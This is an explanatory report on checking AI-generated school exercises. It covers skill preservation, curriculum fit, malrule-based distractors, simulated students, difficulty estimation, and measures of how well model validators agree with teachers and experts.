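In a Led Zeppelin-themed rewrite of the exercise (−7) · (−1.1), a fan buys seven stickers at $1.10 each. The answer is still 7.7, so a validator that solves the exercise and compares its answer with the key finds no error. But the rewrite contains no negative numbers, and Ikram and colleagues note that it would be unsuitable for a teacher who wants students to practice them.

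Comparing the calculations in the original and rewritten exercises catches the change in skill. A model writes each version as an expression, here (−7) × (−1.1) and 7 × 1.10, and a program checks that the operations, signs and kinds of number match. The program has to keep the minus signs, because without them both versions contain the same numbers, 7 and 1.1. Without such a check, teachers have to catch these changes themselves. In the ChatGPT study by Walkington and colleagues, one teacher had to write, "Do it again, but use decimals like the original problem."

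Even if the two expressions match, the student may not practice the skill. The story about the falling water level also translates into (−7) × (−1.1), but a student can see that the water was higher seven minutes ago and multiply 7 by 1.1 without thinking about negative numbers. A thorough check therefore also has to consider which methods students could use to reach the answer.

### Matching a curriculum standard

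An exercise written from scratch has no original to compare with, so the validator can check it against a curriculum standard, a written statement of what students in a grade should be able to do. The EDUMATH project of Christ and colleagues used Virginia's standards for grades 3 to 5 because they limit the size of the numbers and the number of steps. The Common Core standards, which many other states use, are not always that specific.

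One fourth-grade standard covers multiplication with factors of up to two or three digits. A problem about 14 boxes that hold 25 Poké Balls each fits it. In another generated problem, a school orders 24 boxes of 15 books and arranges them in displays of 8. The answer key correctly gives 45 displays, but the problem fails because it also requires division, which the standard doesn't include.

According to Christ and colleagues, a problem can miss a standard by being too hard for it, leaving out an important part of it, having nothing to do with it, or needing mathematics beyond it. Leaving out an important part is the most common. They also sorted the faulty problems written by Qwen 3 30B, an open model from Alibaba, by main fault. Missing the standard was the main fault in 60.5 percent of them, and being unsolvable was the main fault in only 1.5 percent.

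People also find standards hard to apply. One problem in Christ and colleagues' collection of human-written problems is labeled as *single-step* division with remainders. Candies are sold in packages of 8, Sarah eats 20, and the student has to work out how many remain. The stored solution takes several steps (dividing, rounding up to 3 packages, multiplying and subtracting), and the problem never states how many packages Sarah had. Two people and two models had reviewed the collection's labels and solutions before it supplied examples for generating new problems.

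### What teachers agreed on in EDUMATH

To get labels for generated problems, Christ and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, write 3,012 problems with solutions. They recruited 1,372 people who identified themselves as US teachers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Two teachers judged each problem on four criteria, a third joined if they disagreed, and the majority decided. The first two agreed as follows:

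| Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Solvable, with one right answer | 90.1% |
| Solution correct and readable | 76.6% |
| Appropriate for a school setting | 77.5% |
| Matches the standard | 75.3% |
| Meets all four criteria | 65.5% |

Teachers agreed least often on the overall verdict because a problem has to pass all four criteria, so a disagreement on any of them can change the result. About half of the problems were labeled as passing. Two teachers who each passed half of the problems at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so 65.5 percent agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.3. This disagreement also affects any validator that learns from these labels.

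Christ and colleagues then had Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, judge every problem by the same criteria. They changed a problem's label to a fail if the teachers had passed it but Gemma rejected it, and they kept all of the teachers' rejections. This left 1,552 passing problems.

### A small filter and a model judge

Christ and colleagues used the labels to train a small text classifier that sorts problems into pass and fail. It was right on 79 percent of the held-out test problems. That is a moderate improvement over a classifier that passes everything, which would be right about 60 percent of the time, because about 60 percent of the training problems were sound.

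This filter was applied to the output of Qwen 3 30B, without training Qwen itself any further. Of 1,000 problems from Qwen alone, 87.3 percent met all criteria. With the filter, 94.6 percent did. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each reached 92.8 percent on 250 problems, too close to the result for Qwen with the filter to tell which is better.

A filter that is wrong one time in five can raise quality this much because most of the problems it checks are already sound. Suppose it misjudges 21 percent of both the sound and the faulty problems. Out of 873 sound and 127 faulty problems, it keeps about 690 sound and 27 faulty ones, so about 96 percent of the remaining problems are sound. It also discards 183 sound problems.

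However, the 94.6 percent comes from Gemma's scoring of the final problems, and Gemma had also overruled some of the teachers' passes in the training labels. The filter had therefore partly learned to reject what Gemma rejects, so Gemma's scores would rise somewhat even if teachers saw no improvement.

To compare Gemma with people, two members of Christ and colleagues' team labeled 100 of the final problems. Their overall verdicts matched each other on 76 percent of the problems (kappa 0.34) and matched Gemma's on 75 percent on average (kappa 0.30). The team concluded that the scores were reliable, but matching people who often disagree with each other is weak evidence of that. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain from 87.3 to 94.6 percent is real. Teachers could have settled that by judging a mixture of filtered and unfiltered problems without knowing which were which.

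The team also tried problems from the filtered model with 94 pupils in two schools. At the first school, 82 fourth graders got one worksheet a week for four weeks. Each worksheet had a human-written problem and a generated one about a topic that teachers expected the class to like, such as Superman. At the second school, 12 pupils in grades 3 to 5 who were getting extra help with mathematics received problems about their own interests.

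Pupils solved both kinds of problem at similar rates, and the difference was not statistically significant. They preferred the generated problems, including 11 of 12 pupils in the second school, mostly because of the topic. This is encouraging, but teachers had screened every worksheet first, so we can't tell from this test what would happen if the filter were the only check. The test also didn't measure whether the problems taught pupils the skill in the standard.

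### Distractors that come from real mistakes

In a multiple-choice exercise, the distractors also have to match common mistakes in using the skill. For example, a problem might ask for the straight-line distance back to the start after someone walks 8 blocks east, then 3 blocks north. The correct answer is √(8² + 3²), about 8.5 blocks. A common mistake is to add the two distances and get 11. If 11 is not among the options, a student who makes this mistake has to guess, and the teacher can't see what went wrong.

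*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) implements 101 documented malrules as small computer programs. A malrule is a wrong procedure that a student applies consistently, such as adding the tops and bottoms of two fractions separately to get 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Each malrule comes with a program for the correct method and templates for problems in which the mistake occurs.

A distractor validator could run these programs on the exercise's numbers and check that the most likely wrong answers are among the options. It could also try to trace each distractor back to a mistake and reject any it can't trace. Asking a model to predict the wrong answers is less reliable. Chen and colleagues showed nine models one wrong answer from a student and asked what the same student would answer to a problem in a different form. The models solved 66 percent of the problems correctly but predicted only 40 percent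 of the wrong answers.

Even when Chen and colleagues told three larger models which mistake to make, the models produced the expected wrong answer only 47.5 percent of the time. The nine models tested had at most 120 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may do better. A program makes its mistake the same way every time, but it covers only the mistakes that somebody has written down, and a model still has to pick out the numbers from the story.

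Models also have trouble recognizing whether a wrong answer shows the intended kind of mistake. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) gave GPT-5 the correct answers to 20 university-level questions, along with definitions of five kinds of error, and asked for one wrong solution of each kind per question. Yang and Li judged that 18 percent of the 100 solutions didn't show the requested error, but GPT-5 found a mismatch in only 8 percent. The gap was widest for errors in which a student fails to see how the parts of a problem fit together. Yang and Li found that half of these solutions missed the target, while GPT-5 found that a fifth did. A generator that checks its own distractors may therefore pass many that don't show the mistake the teacher wants to find.

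### When a wrong method gives the right answer

With some numbers, a wrong method still gives the right answer. If a multiplication exercise asks for 2 × 2, a student who adds gets 4 and the platform marks her correct. Similarly, the area and circumference of a circle of radius 2 are both 4π, so a student who confuses the two formulas still gets the right number.

Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, analyzed 20,964 student responses to 15 questions from Eedi, a mathematics platform. Each response came with the student's explanation and an expert's label. In 343 responses (1.6 percent), the student had the right answer for a wrong reason.

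Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71 percent of these cases. One was (−8) − (−5). A student might subtract 5 from 8 and put a minus sign in front because the numbers are negative, which gives the correct answer, −3. The same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. The other question asked for A in A/10 = 9/15. Students could get the correct answer, 6, by subtracting 3 from 9 or by following a procedure without understanding proportions.

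Both questions test a procedure, but the fault lay in their particular numbers. Once Imran and Bulathwela removed these two, the remaining procedural questions produced hidden mistakes no more often than conceptual ones. The study had only 15 questions, so the 71 percent may not carry over to other question banks, but the cause is easy to look for in any exercise.

Imran and Bulathwela recommend checking for it while writing the question, by testing whether known errors lead to the right answer and changing the numbers if they do. With mistakes stored as programs, a validator can do this automatically:

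```
for each known mistake in this skill:
    wrong = answer that the mistake gives with these numbers
    if wrong equals the answer key:
        reject: "this mistake gives the right answer"
```

These examples show how the check would work:

| Exercise | Right answer | Mistake | Answer with the mistake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | Adding | 4 | Reject |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | Adding | 5 | Pass |
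| Area of a circle, radius 2 | 4π | Circumference formula | 4π | Reject |
| Area of a circle, radius 6 | 36π | Circumference formula | 12π | Pass |
| (−8) − (−5) | −3 | Subtract 5 from 8, add a minus sign | −3 | Reject |
| 408 − 384 | 24 | Borrowing without reducing the next digit | 124 | Pass |

Chen and colleagues built a similar safeguard into MalruleLib, which chooses the digits in a borrowing problem so that the student has to borrow. If a personalization tool changed 408 − 384 to 488 − 384, a student who can't borrow would still get the right answer, 104, because the new problem doesn't require borrowing. Both versions are three-digit subtractions, so a validator that checks only the operation and the size of the numbers would miss the difference.

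The check also rejects the exercise that the Led Zeppelin rewrite started from. A student who ignores both minus signs in (−7) · (−1.1) still gets the correct answer, 7.7. Changing the numbers can't help, because the product of two negative numbers is always the same as the product without the signs. The exercise needs to be paired with one where ignoring the sign gives the wrong answer, such as (−7) · 1.1. So a validator may have to judge a set of exercises together, since each one can be fine as practice but reveal little about the skill by itself.

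Wrong reasoning behind a right answer is harder to detect afterwards, from the student's explanation, than to prevent before release. The best model in Imran and Bulathwela's comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, detected 84 percent of 61 right answers with wrong reasoning. A smaller model that they had trained on Eedi responses detected 57 percent. But such answers are so rare that even Gemini would raise about four false alarms for each one it found, and students with sound reasoning would have to defend it to the platform. Changing the exercise's numbers before release, so that the wrong reasoning no longer gives the right answer, avoids these false alarms.

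### Simulated students

Another way to test an exercise before release is to have models attempt it in the role of students. Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing High-Quality Programming Tasks with LLM-based Expert and Student Agents*, did this for Python programming. Their system, PyTaskSyn, takes a theme and a few programming concepts. It returns a task description and a set of hidden tests that check the student's program. It works in three stages:

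1. An "expert", GPT-4o, writes the task, the tests and a solution. If the solution fails the tests, the system rejects the task.
2. A "tutor", also GPT-4o, writes its own solution. The tests must accept this solution and exercise every line of it. The tutor also judges whether the task fits the theme and strictly requires every listed concept.
3. Twenty "students", played by the weaker GPT-4o-mini, see only the description and write a program each. At least half of the programs must pass the tests.

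If a task fails, the system writes a new one, up to ten times, and returns nothing if they all fail. The last stage is based on the idea that most of the students will fail a task if its description leaves out something important.

Two programming experts rated 250 generated tasks as good or poor, independently of the system's verdicts, and agreed with a kappa of 0.8. PyTaskSyn returned a task for 84.0 percent of the 25 combinations of theme and concepts, and 87.3 percent of the returned tasks were good. A single GPT-style judge that assessed everything at once reached less than 60 percent. On average, only one to three tasks out of ten passed PyTaskSyn's filter.

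Nguyen and colleagues also tested the tutor and the students separately. The table gives the experts' average scores, from 0 to 1, for the tasks that each method let through:

| Check | Correct tests | Fits theme and concepts | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| One model as judge | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Tutor only | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Students only | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
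| All stages | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The simulated students made the tasks clearer but did not improve how well they matched the intended concepts. One of the rejected tasks was supposed to practice dictionaries, Python's structure for looking up values by name, but didn't require them. A student, simulated or real, can solve such a task without a dictionary and has no reason to object. The tutor noticed these cases because it was instructed to check the concepts.

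In a further test, ten tutors and graduate students solved tasks without knowing who had written them. They rated PyTaskSyn's tasks about as highly as an expert's for fit with the concepts (0.92 against 0.95) and for clarity (0.90 against 0.95). Each PyTaskSyn task took 1.3 minutes to create, compared with 25 for the expert's, and cost 13 cents. But PyTaskSyn's tasks were easier, as participants solved all of them and only 84 percent of the expert's. The participants also averaged almost seven years of Python experience, so they are poor stand-ins for beginners.

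The passing threshold may be part of the reason. Clear but hard tasks fail the third stage just as confusing ones do, so the simulated students could be removing the most demanding tasks. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how the threshold affects difficulty. A platform could look at why the simulated students fail. If their programs all do different things, the description is probably vague, but if the students all attempt the same thing and get it wrong, the task may just be hard.

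Simulated students may also not closely resemble real ones. PyTaskSyn tells GPT-4o-mini only that it is a student in a Python course, so the simulated student's failures reflect what the model can't do. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a capable model told to act as someone with partial knowledge still uses what it knows. It also cites measurements showing that simulated students differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and in the errors they make. According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), the errors can be superficial departures from an expert's reasoning instead of a stable misconception.

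*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 produced a plausible mix of student bugs only when researchers described the common errors and how often they occur. A validator could check whether an exercise requires a particular skill by simulating a student who lacks only that skill. If a simulated student who ignores minus signs still gets full marks, the exercise doesn't test negative numbers. Models follow described mistakes poorly, so it is safer to run the mistake as a program wherever one exists.

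### Difficulty

An exercise can match the standard and still be far too easy or too hard for the class. The simplest check is to ask a model to rate the exercise's difficulty, but models judge difficulty poorly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of more than 20 models with results from real test-takers. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.28. For mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, it was 0.41.

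Stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The models' ratings agreed with each other more than with the students' results, so averaging several models' ratings doesn't solve the problem. The models also tended to underestimate how hard questions were, probably because a question that a model solves easily gives it little information about where a student would struggle.

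Counting simulated students' right answers works better, at least in one test. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of US students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They had open models answer each question as a class of students at four levels, from "below basic" to "advanced". The correlation between the simulated and real students' shares of right answers reached 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

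They also used a standard formula from test design to estimate the difficulty of each question:

```
chance of a right answer = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))
```

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If the question is one unit harder, the chance falls to about 27 percent. The formula separates a question's difficulty from the ability of the class that answered it, so a platform could use the difficulty estimate for a stronger or weaker class.

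Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that are weaker at mathematics make better simulated students. Gemma 2 9B answered 72 percent of the questions correctly, and its predictions of difficulty had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 with actual difficulty. Llama 3 8B answered 81 percent correctly and reached only about 0.43. But Qwen 3 4B answered 93 percent correctly and still predicted difficulty better than Llama, with correlations around 0.60, so a model's family may matter as much as its mathematical ability. The highest correlations also come from the best of many setups. The questions and their results are public, so some models may have seen them in training, and predicting the difficulty of a new exercise would be harder.

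A platform can often start checking a personalized exercise from the record of how many students solved the original, but that record applies only if the numbers and steps stay comparable. In the classroom study by Walkington and colleagues, teachers found no mathematical errors in the final problems but asked for different numbers 16 times. One wanted 75 percent instead of 90 percent, and another changed "$6 to $6.67", which turns a calculation many seventh graders can do in their heads into one most would do on paper.

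## How often validators agree with experts

To find out how often validators are wrong, researchers ask teachers or subject specialists to judge the same exercises and then compare the verdicts. A single agreement rate can be misleading because most exercises from a good generator are sound, so a validator can agree with an expert on nearly all of them without catching any faults.

### Catch rate, false rejection rate and kappa

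Suppose an expert reads 1,000 exercises and finds 20 of them faulty. A validator judges the same exercises:

| | Validator rejects | Validator passes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert finds a fault | 16 | 4 |
| Expert finds no fault | 20 | 960 |

The validator rejects 16 of the 20 exercises that the experts rejected, a catch rate of 80 percent. It also rejects 20 of the 980 that they accepted, a false rejection rate of about 2 percent. The validator and the experts agree on 976 of the 1,000 exercises, but overall agreement is a poor measure here because a program that passed every exercise would agree with the experts on 980.

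Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater passes an exercise. Here the expert passes 98 percent and the validator 96.4 percent. If their verdicts were independent, they would both pass an exercise 94.5 percent of the time and both reject it less than 0.1 percent of the time. Kappa is then (0.976 − 0.945) / (1 − 0.945), or about 0.56, compared with 0 for the program that passes everything.

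Kappa has a weakness too, because it changes with the share of faulty exercises. If 500 of the 1,000 were faulty and the validator kept the same catch rate and false rejection rate, its kappa would be 0.78. A low kappa can therefore come from a poor validator or from a decent one tested on very few faulty exercises. The catch rate doesn't have this problem, but estimating it well requires a fair number of faulty exercises.

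All three measures treat the expert's verdict as correct. If experts often disagree with each other, as the teachers in EDUMATH did, even an excellent validator will score poorly.

### The 45-problem test

Ikram and colleagues had their three raters pass or fail 45 first drafts for realism, readability and authenticity, using the same criteria as the validators. They left out solvability because too few drafts failed it. They then compared each validator's verdicts with the raters' majority verdicts. The last column of the table shows how well the raters agreed, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

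| Quality | Agreement with majority | Chance agreement | Kappa | Kappa among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 66.7% | 51% | 0.322 | 0.310 |
| Readability | 80.0% | 72% | 0.281 | 0.095 |
| Authenticity | 51.1% | 44% | 0.133 | 0.023 |

Ikram and colleagues don't list chance agreement, but it can be calculated from observed agreement and kappa. For readability it is (0.800 − 0.281) / (1 − 0.281), or about 0.72. It is this high because the validator and the majority each passed most drafts. The validator's 80 percent agreement is only 8 points above chance, out of a possible 28, so readability has a lower kappa than realism despite having the highest agreement.

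With only 45 drafts, very few sets of whole numbers fit both the published agreement and the published kappa, so it is possible to work back to the counts. For readability, the validator and the majority both passed 33 drafts, both rejected 3 and split on the other 9. The same arithmetic gives each validator's catch rate and false rejection rate, measured against the majority. Where more than one set of counts fits, the table gives the range:

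| Quality | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 60–72% | 28–40% |
| Readability | 3 of 7 or 3 of 8 | 11–13% |
| Authenticity | 100% | 54% or 85% |

The validator and the raters agreed on authenticity for 51 percent of the stories. All 22 disagreements must have gone the same way as the one over the baseball story, which the validator rejected and the raters passed. The validator was much stricter than the raters, and it never passed a story that their majority rejected. In a loop with a refinement agent, such a validator mostly wastes computing time on stories that people already find acceptable, though each needless rewrite can also introduce a new fault.

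However, the raters' majority is a weak standard. Their agreement on authenticity was barely above chance, so three other raters could easily have produced a different majority. None of the original raters was a middle school student, and students' opinions on authenticity matter most. Ikram and colleagues call for a larger evaluation, preferably with teachers and students.

They also observe that validators and people agree about as well as people agree among themselves. This comparison favors the validators, because they are compared with the majority of three raters, which is more consistent than any one rater. In Wei and colleagues' study of environmental science questions, Phi-2's choice of answers had an average kappa of 0.76 with individual teachers and 0.87 with the teachers' majority.

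A sample of 45 also leaves wide margins of error. The 67 percent agreement on realism could be about 14 points higher or lower, and its kappa could plausibly lie between 0.04 and 0.60. The catch rate for readability is based on only seven or eight drafts. This test is too small to establish that the validators do better on realism than on authenticity, though they may well do so.

### CODE-GEN's seven checks

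In *CODE-GEN*, Duan, Nwanganga and Wang (2026) tested a validator on a larger set, made up of multiple-choice questions for introductory Python courses. An instructor uploads learning objectives, sample questions and code. The system retrieves the samples closest to a chosen topic, and a generator based on GPT-4.1 writes a question (with code where needed), four options and feedback on each option. A validator based on GPT-5-mini then judges each question on seven qualities and gives a reason for each verdict.

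The validator can use a calculator, which evaluates arithmetic expressions in the correct order of operations, and a code runner, which executes the question's Python in a closed environment and returns the output. Duan and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini as the validator over Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 because it found errors such as wrong answer keys most reliably.

Six people with long experience of teaching introductory programming judged 288 questions, with a different set for each person. For every quality, they clicked Agree or Disagree on the validator's verdict, which gave 2,016 judgments. The paper reports percentages, and the table converts them into counts:

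| Quality | Sound, passed | Faulty, passed | Faulty, rejected | Sound, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question is clear | 282 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Code is valid and fits the concept | 275 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Question matches the objective | 284 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Marked answer is correct | 265 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Feedback on the right answer is good | 266 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Distractors are good | 230 | 45 | at most 13 | at most 13 |
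| Feedback on distractors is good | 248 | 27 | at most 13 | at most 13 |

In each of the last two rows, the validator rejected 13 questions, and the paper's text doesn't report how many of those rejections were correct.

Duan and colleagues call the share in the first column the success rate. It mostly reflects how good the generator is. The rate runs from 79.9 to 98.6 percent, and they conclude that the system is highly reliable on clarity, code, objectives and answer keys. On clarity, however, the validator passed all 288 questions, including the six that the experts found unclear, so removing this check would have changed nothing.

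The code check is similar. The validator could run every program, yet it caught none of the nine faulty ones. The criterion requires code to run without errors and to demonstrate the intended concept. Running the code can't test the second requirement, and the missed faults may have been of that kind.

The validator caught eight of the 12 wrong answer keys among the 288 questions, a catch rate of 67 percent. Discarding every question that failed this check would have reduced the share with wrong keys from 4.2 to 1.5 percent (4 of the remaining 269). It would also have removed 11 sound questions, a false rejection rate of 4 percent. The validator agreed with the experts on 94.8 percent of questions, slightly below the 95.8 percent that a program passing everything would have reached. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a fairer measure and was about 0.49. The catch rate is uncertain,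 since 8 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 90 percent.

Some of the 11 wrong rejections came from confusing an option's value with its position. In one question, the right answer was the value 2, in the first position. The validator worked out the value correctly but took the marked answer to be the second option and rejected the answer key. In other cases, it approved the question in its written reasoning but then rejected it. An ordinary program could prevent the first error by looking up the text of the marked option and comparing it with the validator's answer.

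The validator did worst on distractors. It passed 45 sets that the experts considered poor, 15.6 percent of all the questions. It caught at most 13 of the 58 poor sets, about a fifth. The experts' average agreement rate of 82.5 percent suggests that it caught seven or eight, closer to one in seven. One expert called the wrong options in a question about removing items from a Python list "obviously wrong" and said better ones would have drawn on the usual confusion between an item's position and its value. A model can identify wrong options by solving the question, but that doesn't show whether a beginner would choose them.

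The experts saw the validator's verdict beside each question before they gave their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects people's judgments. In the study, 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, some with a model's suggested labels and some without. Those who saw suggestions mostly adopted them, were no faster and felt more confident. Using the assisted labels as the standard for grading the model significantly raised its measured performance.

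CODE-GEN's experts knew their subject far better than crowdworkers, and an answer key is either right or wrong, so the effect on the answer-key row is probably small. Whether a distractor is good is a matter of judgment, like the themes in the experiment. If some experts clicked Agree on poor distractors that they would have noticed on their own, the true catch rate is lower than a fifth. Only one expert reviewed each question, so it is unknown how far the experts agreed with each other.

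### Which checks worked on physics problems

Geisler and Kortemeyer tested a longer list of checks on the ETH Zurich physics problems. The 34 students had 90 minutes with the chatbot, which showed them two candidate problems at a time and let them choose one to work on. Kortemeyer, who has taught introductory physics for over two decades, then spent several days labeling all 543 problems, giving about 10,000 ratings. Three inexpensive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, judged the same qualities.

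Geisler and Kortemeyer score each check with F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of rejections that are correct. They average the F1 for faulty problems and the F1 for sound ones, so a judge that passes everything scores at most 0.5. They call a check reliable if it scores at least 0.80 and poor if it scores below 0.60, and they treat a result as firm only if it covers at least 30 faulty and 30 sound problems.

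Only three checks met both conditions: whether the stored answer is correct, whether the problem states the unit for the answer, and whether it includes a hint about the method. The table compares the first two with checks that did worse, using the best of the three models for each:

| Check | Accuracy | F1 | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer is correct | 86% | 0.83 | 74% |
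| Unit is stated | 90% | 0.84 | 71% |
| Problem is solvable | 91% | 0.61 | 18% |
| Wording is clear | 94% | 0.59 | 13% |
| Information is complete | 80% | 0.58 | 18% |
| Exactly one option is right | 76% | 0.57 | 20% |

The catch rates are estimates calculated from the published averages. For solvability, the catch rate and the share of solvable problems that the model passed average 0.581, so they add up to 1.162. The share passed can't be more than 1, so the catch rate is at least 16 percent. The accuracy of 91 percent and the minimum of 30 unsolvable problems imply that it is below about 22 percent, and the model's precision implies that it is near 18 percent.

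Geisler and Kortemeyer interpret the middling scores to mean that the validators miss roughly 40 percent of the edge cases. The validators did worse on the faulty problems alone, letting four out of five through. The model with 94 percent accuracy on clear wording missed about seven out of eight unclear problems.

Wrong answers may be easier to catch than unsolvable problems because a judge model can check an answer by solving the problem and comparing results. To detect that a problem is unsolvable, the model has to avoid filling in the missing information itself, as a solver does when it assumes that a carton holds 12 eggs.

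Judgments about teaching were the least reliable. Judgments of whether each distractor reflects a different misconception scored 0.38, with an accuracy of 39 percent, which is worse than a coin toss. CODE-GEN also had trouble with distractors. Judgments of a problem's difficulty scored 0.23. The models usually assumed that the student had wanted a straightforward problem, but Kortemeyer found that most requests didn't indicate what the student wanted.

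The list also includes uninformative perfect scores. The judges scored 1.00 on biased language, although none of the 543 problems contained any, and 1.00 on realistic data, where there was only one case to find.

One person supplied all the labels in this study, so a disagreement with a model may reflect either the model's error or that person's habits. The judges were also inexpensive models available in spring 2025. Geisler and Kortemeyer note that newer models such as GPT-5 solve about 90 percent of typical introductory problems. They expect that having a model solve each exercise without seeing the stored answer, then comparing the two answers, would now be much more reliable than the check they tested. Better problem solving may not help as much with detecting unsolvable problems or weak distractors.

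The study also examined which qualities predicted students' choices between two problems. A statistical model used the expert's labels to predict whether a student had chosen a problem. It was right 84 percent of the time for numerical problems but only 59 percent of the time for multiple-choice problems. The most important features for numerical problems were a stated unit and a hint about the method. In an analysis of both formats together, the hint was the most important feature, and students preferred numerical problems to multiple choice. Solvability and clear wording contributed almost nothing.

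Popularity is therefore a poor substitute for checking, because students choose a problem before trying to solve it, when they can't yet know that its key is wrong. Geisler and Kortemeyer use these choices only to decide which checks are worth the computing time, and they keep four: the hint, the correct answer, complete information and the stated unit. Complete information is a questionable choice, because at 0.58 it falls below their own cutoff for a poor check. A platform that relied on it would still release most of its incomplete problems.

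### Agreement among specialists

Agreement was much higher in the evaluation of EduAgentQG. The three mathematics education researchers and the two model judges rated from 0 to 10 how well each question fit its learning objective, and compared the question with a human-written one. Jia and colleagues measured agreement on the ratings with weighted kappa, which counts close ratings such as 7 and 8 as partial agreement.

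| Pair of judges | Fit with objective (weighted kappa) | Preferred question (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Researcher and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Researcher and GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Researcher and both models combined | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The two models together agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. These numbers may be so much better than those for the 45 drafts because the judges were specialists, the instructions spelled out each criterion, and the questions came from five methods of varying quality, which gave judges more real differences to agree on.

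The result doesn't carry over directly to validators. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o graded finished questions, so the figures don't measure the Solver and Educator inside the loop. Ranking two questions is also a different task from finding the one question in fifty that has a fault.

When the models and the researchers disagreed, the models gave higher scores. One objective was a hard sixth-grade question on percentages that required reasoning. The generated question gave a schoolbag's price after a 20 percent discount, 48 yuan, and asked for the original price. The models gave it 8 out of 10 because the student has to work backwards. The researchers gave it 6 because the whole solution is 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60.

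In another case, the goal was a medium-difficulty question on the area of a trapezoid that builds geometric intuition. The models preferred a question that states both bases and the height, describing it as concise and unambiguous. The researchers preferred the human-written question, in which students build the trapezoid from a rectangle and two triangles. A validator with the models' preferences would tend to pass exercises that are clear and correct but rather shallow.

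### Planting known faults

A validator is harder to measure when the generator makes few errors. At CODE-GEN's rate of 12 wrong keys in 288 questions, experts would have to read about 2,400 questions to find 100 wrong keys. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a system that writes English exercises for grades 1 to 12. The system's automatic evaluator passed 97.8 percent of 9,074 exercises. Three models from other companies then judged a sample of 390 without seeing those verdicts. Their agreement with the evaluator on what to accept had a kappa of about 0.13 at the system's actual failure rate, and the models agreed with each other no better. When so few exercises fail, a handful of differing verdicts can bring kappa close to zero, so a low kappa doesn't tell us which judge is right.

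Having experts read only the exercises that passed doesn't show what share of the flawed ones the validators caught. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a panel of models rejects about 36 percent of the exercises. Eight experienced high school teachers rated 446 of the exercises that passed. They found 86.5 percent good and 2.2 percent factually incorrect, and the rest were mainly confusing, irrelevant or open to several valid answers. These ratings are useful before release, but nobody rated the rejected exercises, so the panel's catch rate could be almost anything. Out of 1,000 exercises, 640 would pass, and about 86 of those would be flawed. If all 360 rejected exercises were flawed too, the panel caught 81 percent of the flawed ones. If the rejected exercises were no worse than those that passed, it caught 36 percent,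 the share that random rejection would catch on average.

Reviewers can find difficult cases faster by reading the exercises on which several validators disagree. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), three small models judged whether mathematics problems were solvable and fit their unit. The researchers read all 1,616 problems with a split verdict and overturned the majority in 26.2 percent of them. Many of the disputed problems had no correct option or referred to a missing diagram, while others were valid but had extra information or an unusual answer, such as an undefined slope. Reviewing split verdicts improves the collection, but it can't show what share of faults the models catch, because it leaves out the faults that all three missed.

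A more direct method is to create the faults on purpose. The tester starts with exercises that experts have confirmed as sound, makes a copy of each and puts one known fault into the copy. The validator then judges the originals and the copies, mixed together and one at a time. The share of altered copies that it rejects is the catch rate, and the share of originals that it rejects is the false rejection rate. Each validator needs its own kind of fault, as these examples show:

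| Sound exercise | Planted fault | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Headset, key $48 | Key changed to $50 | Answer key |
| "4 cartons of 12 eggs" | "of 12" deleted | Solvability |
| Center circle with a 6-foot radius | Feet changed to inches | Realism |
| One option reads 0.1818... | 0.181818... added as a distractor | Single right option |
| Story that needs (−7) × (−1.1) | Story that needs 7 × 1.10 | Intended skill |

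With 100 planted faults of one kind, a measured catch rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, much narrower than with 12 naturally occurring faults. Experts also have less to do, because they only need to confirm that the original exercises are sound.

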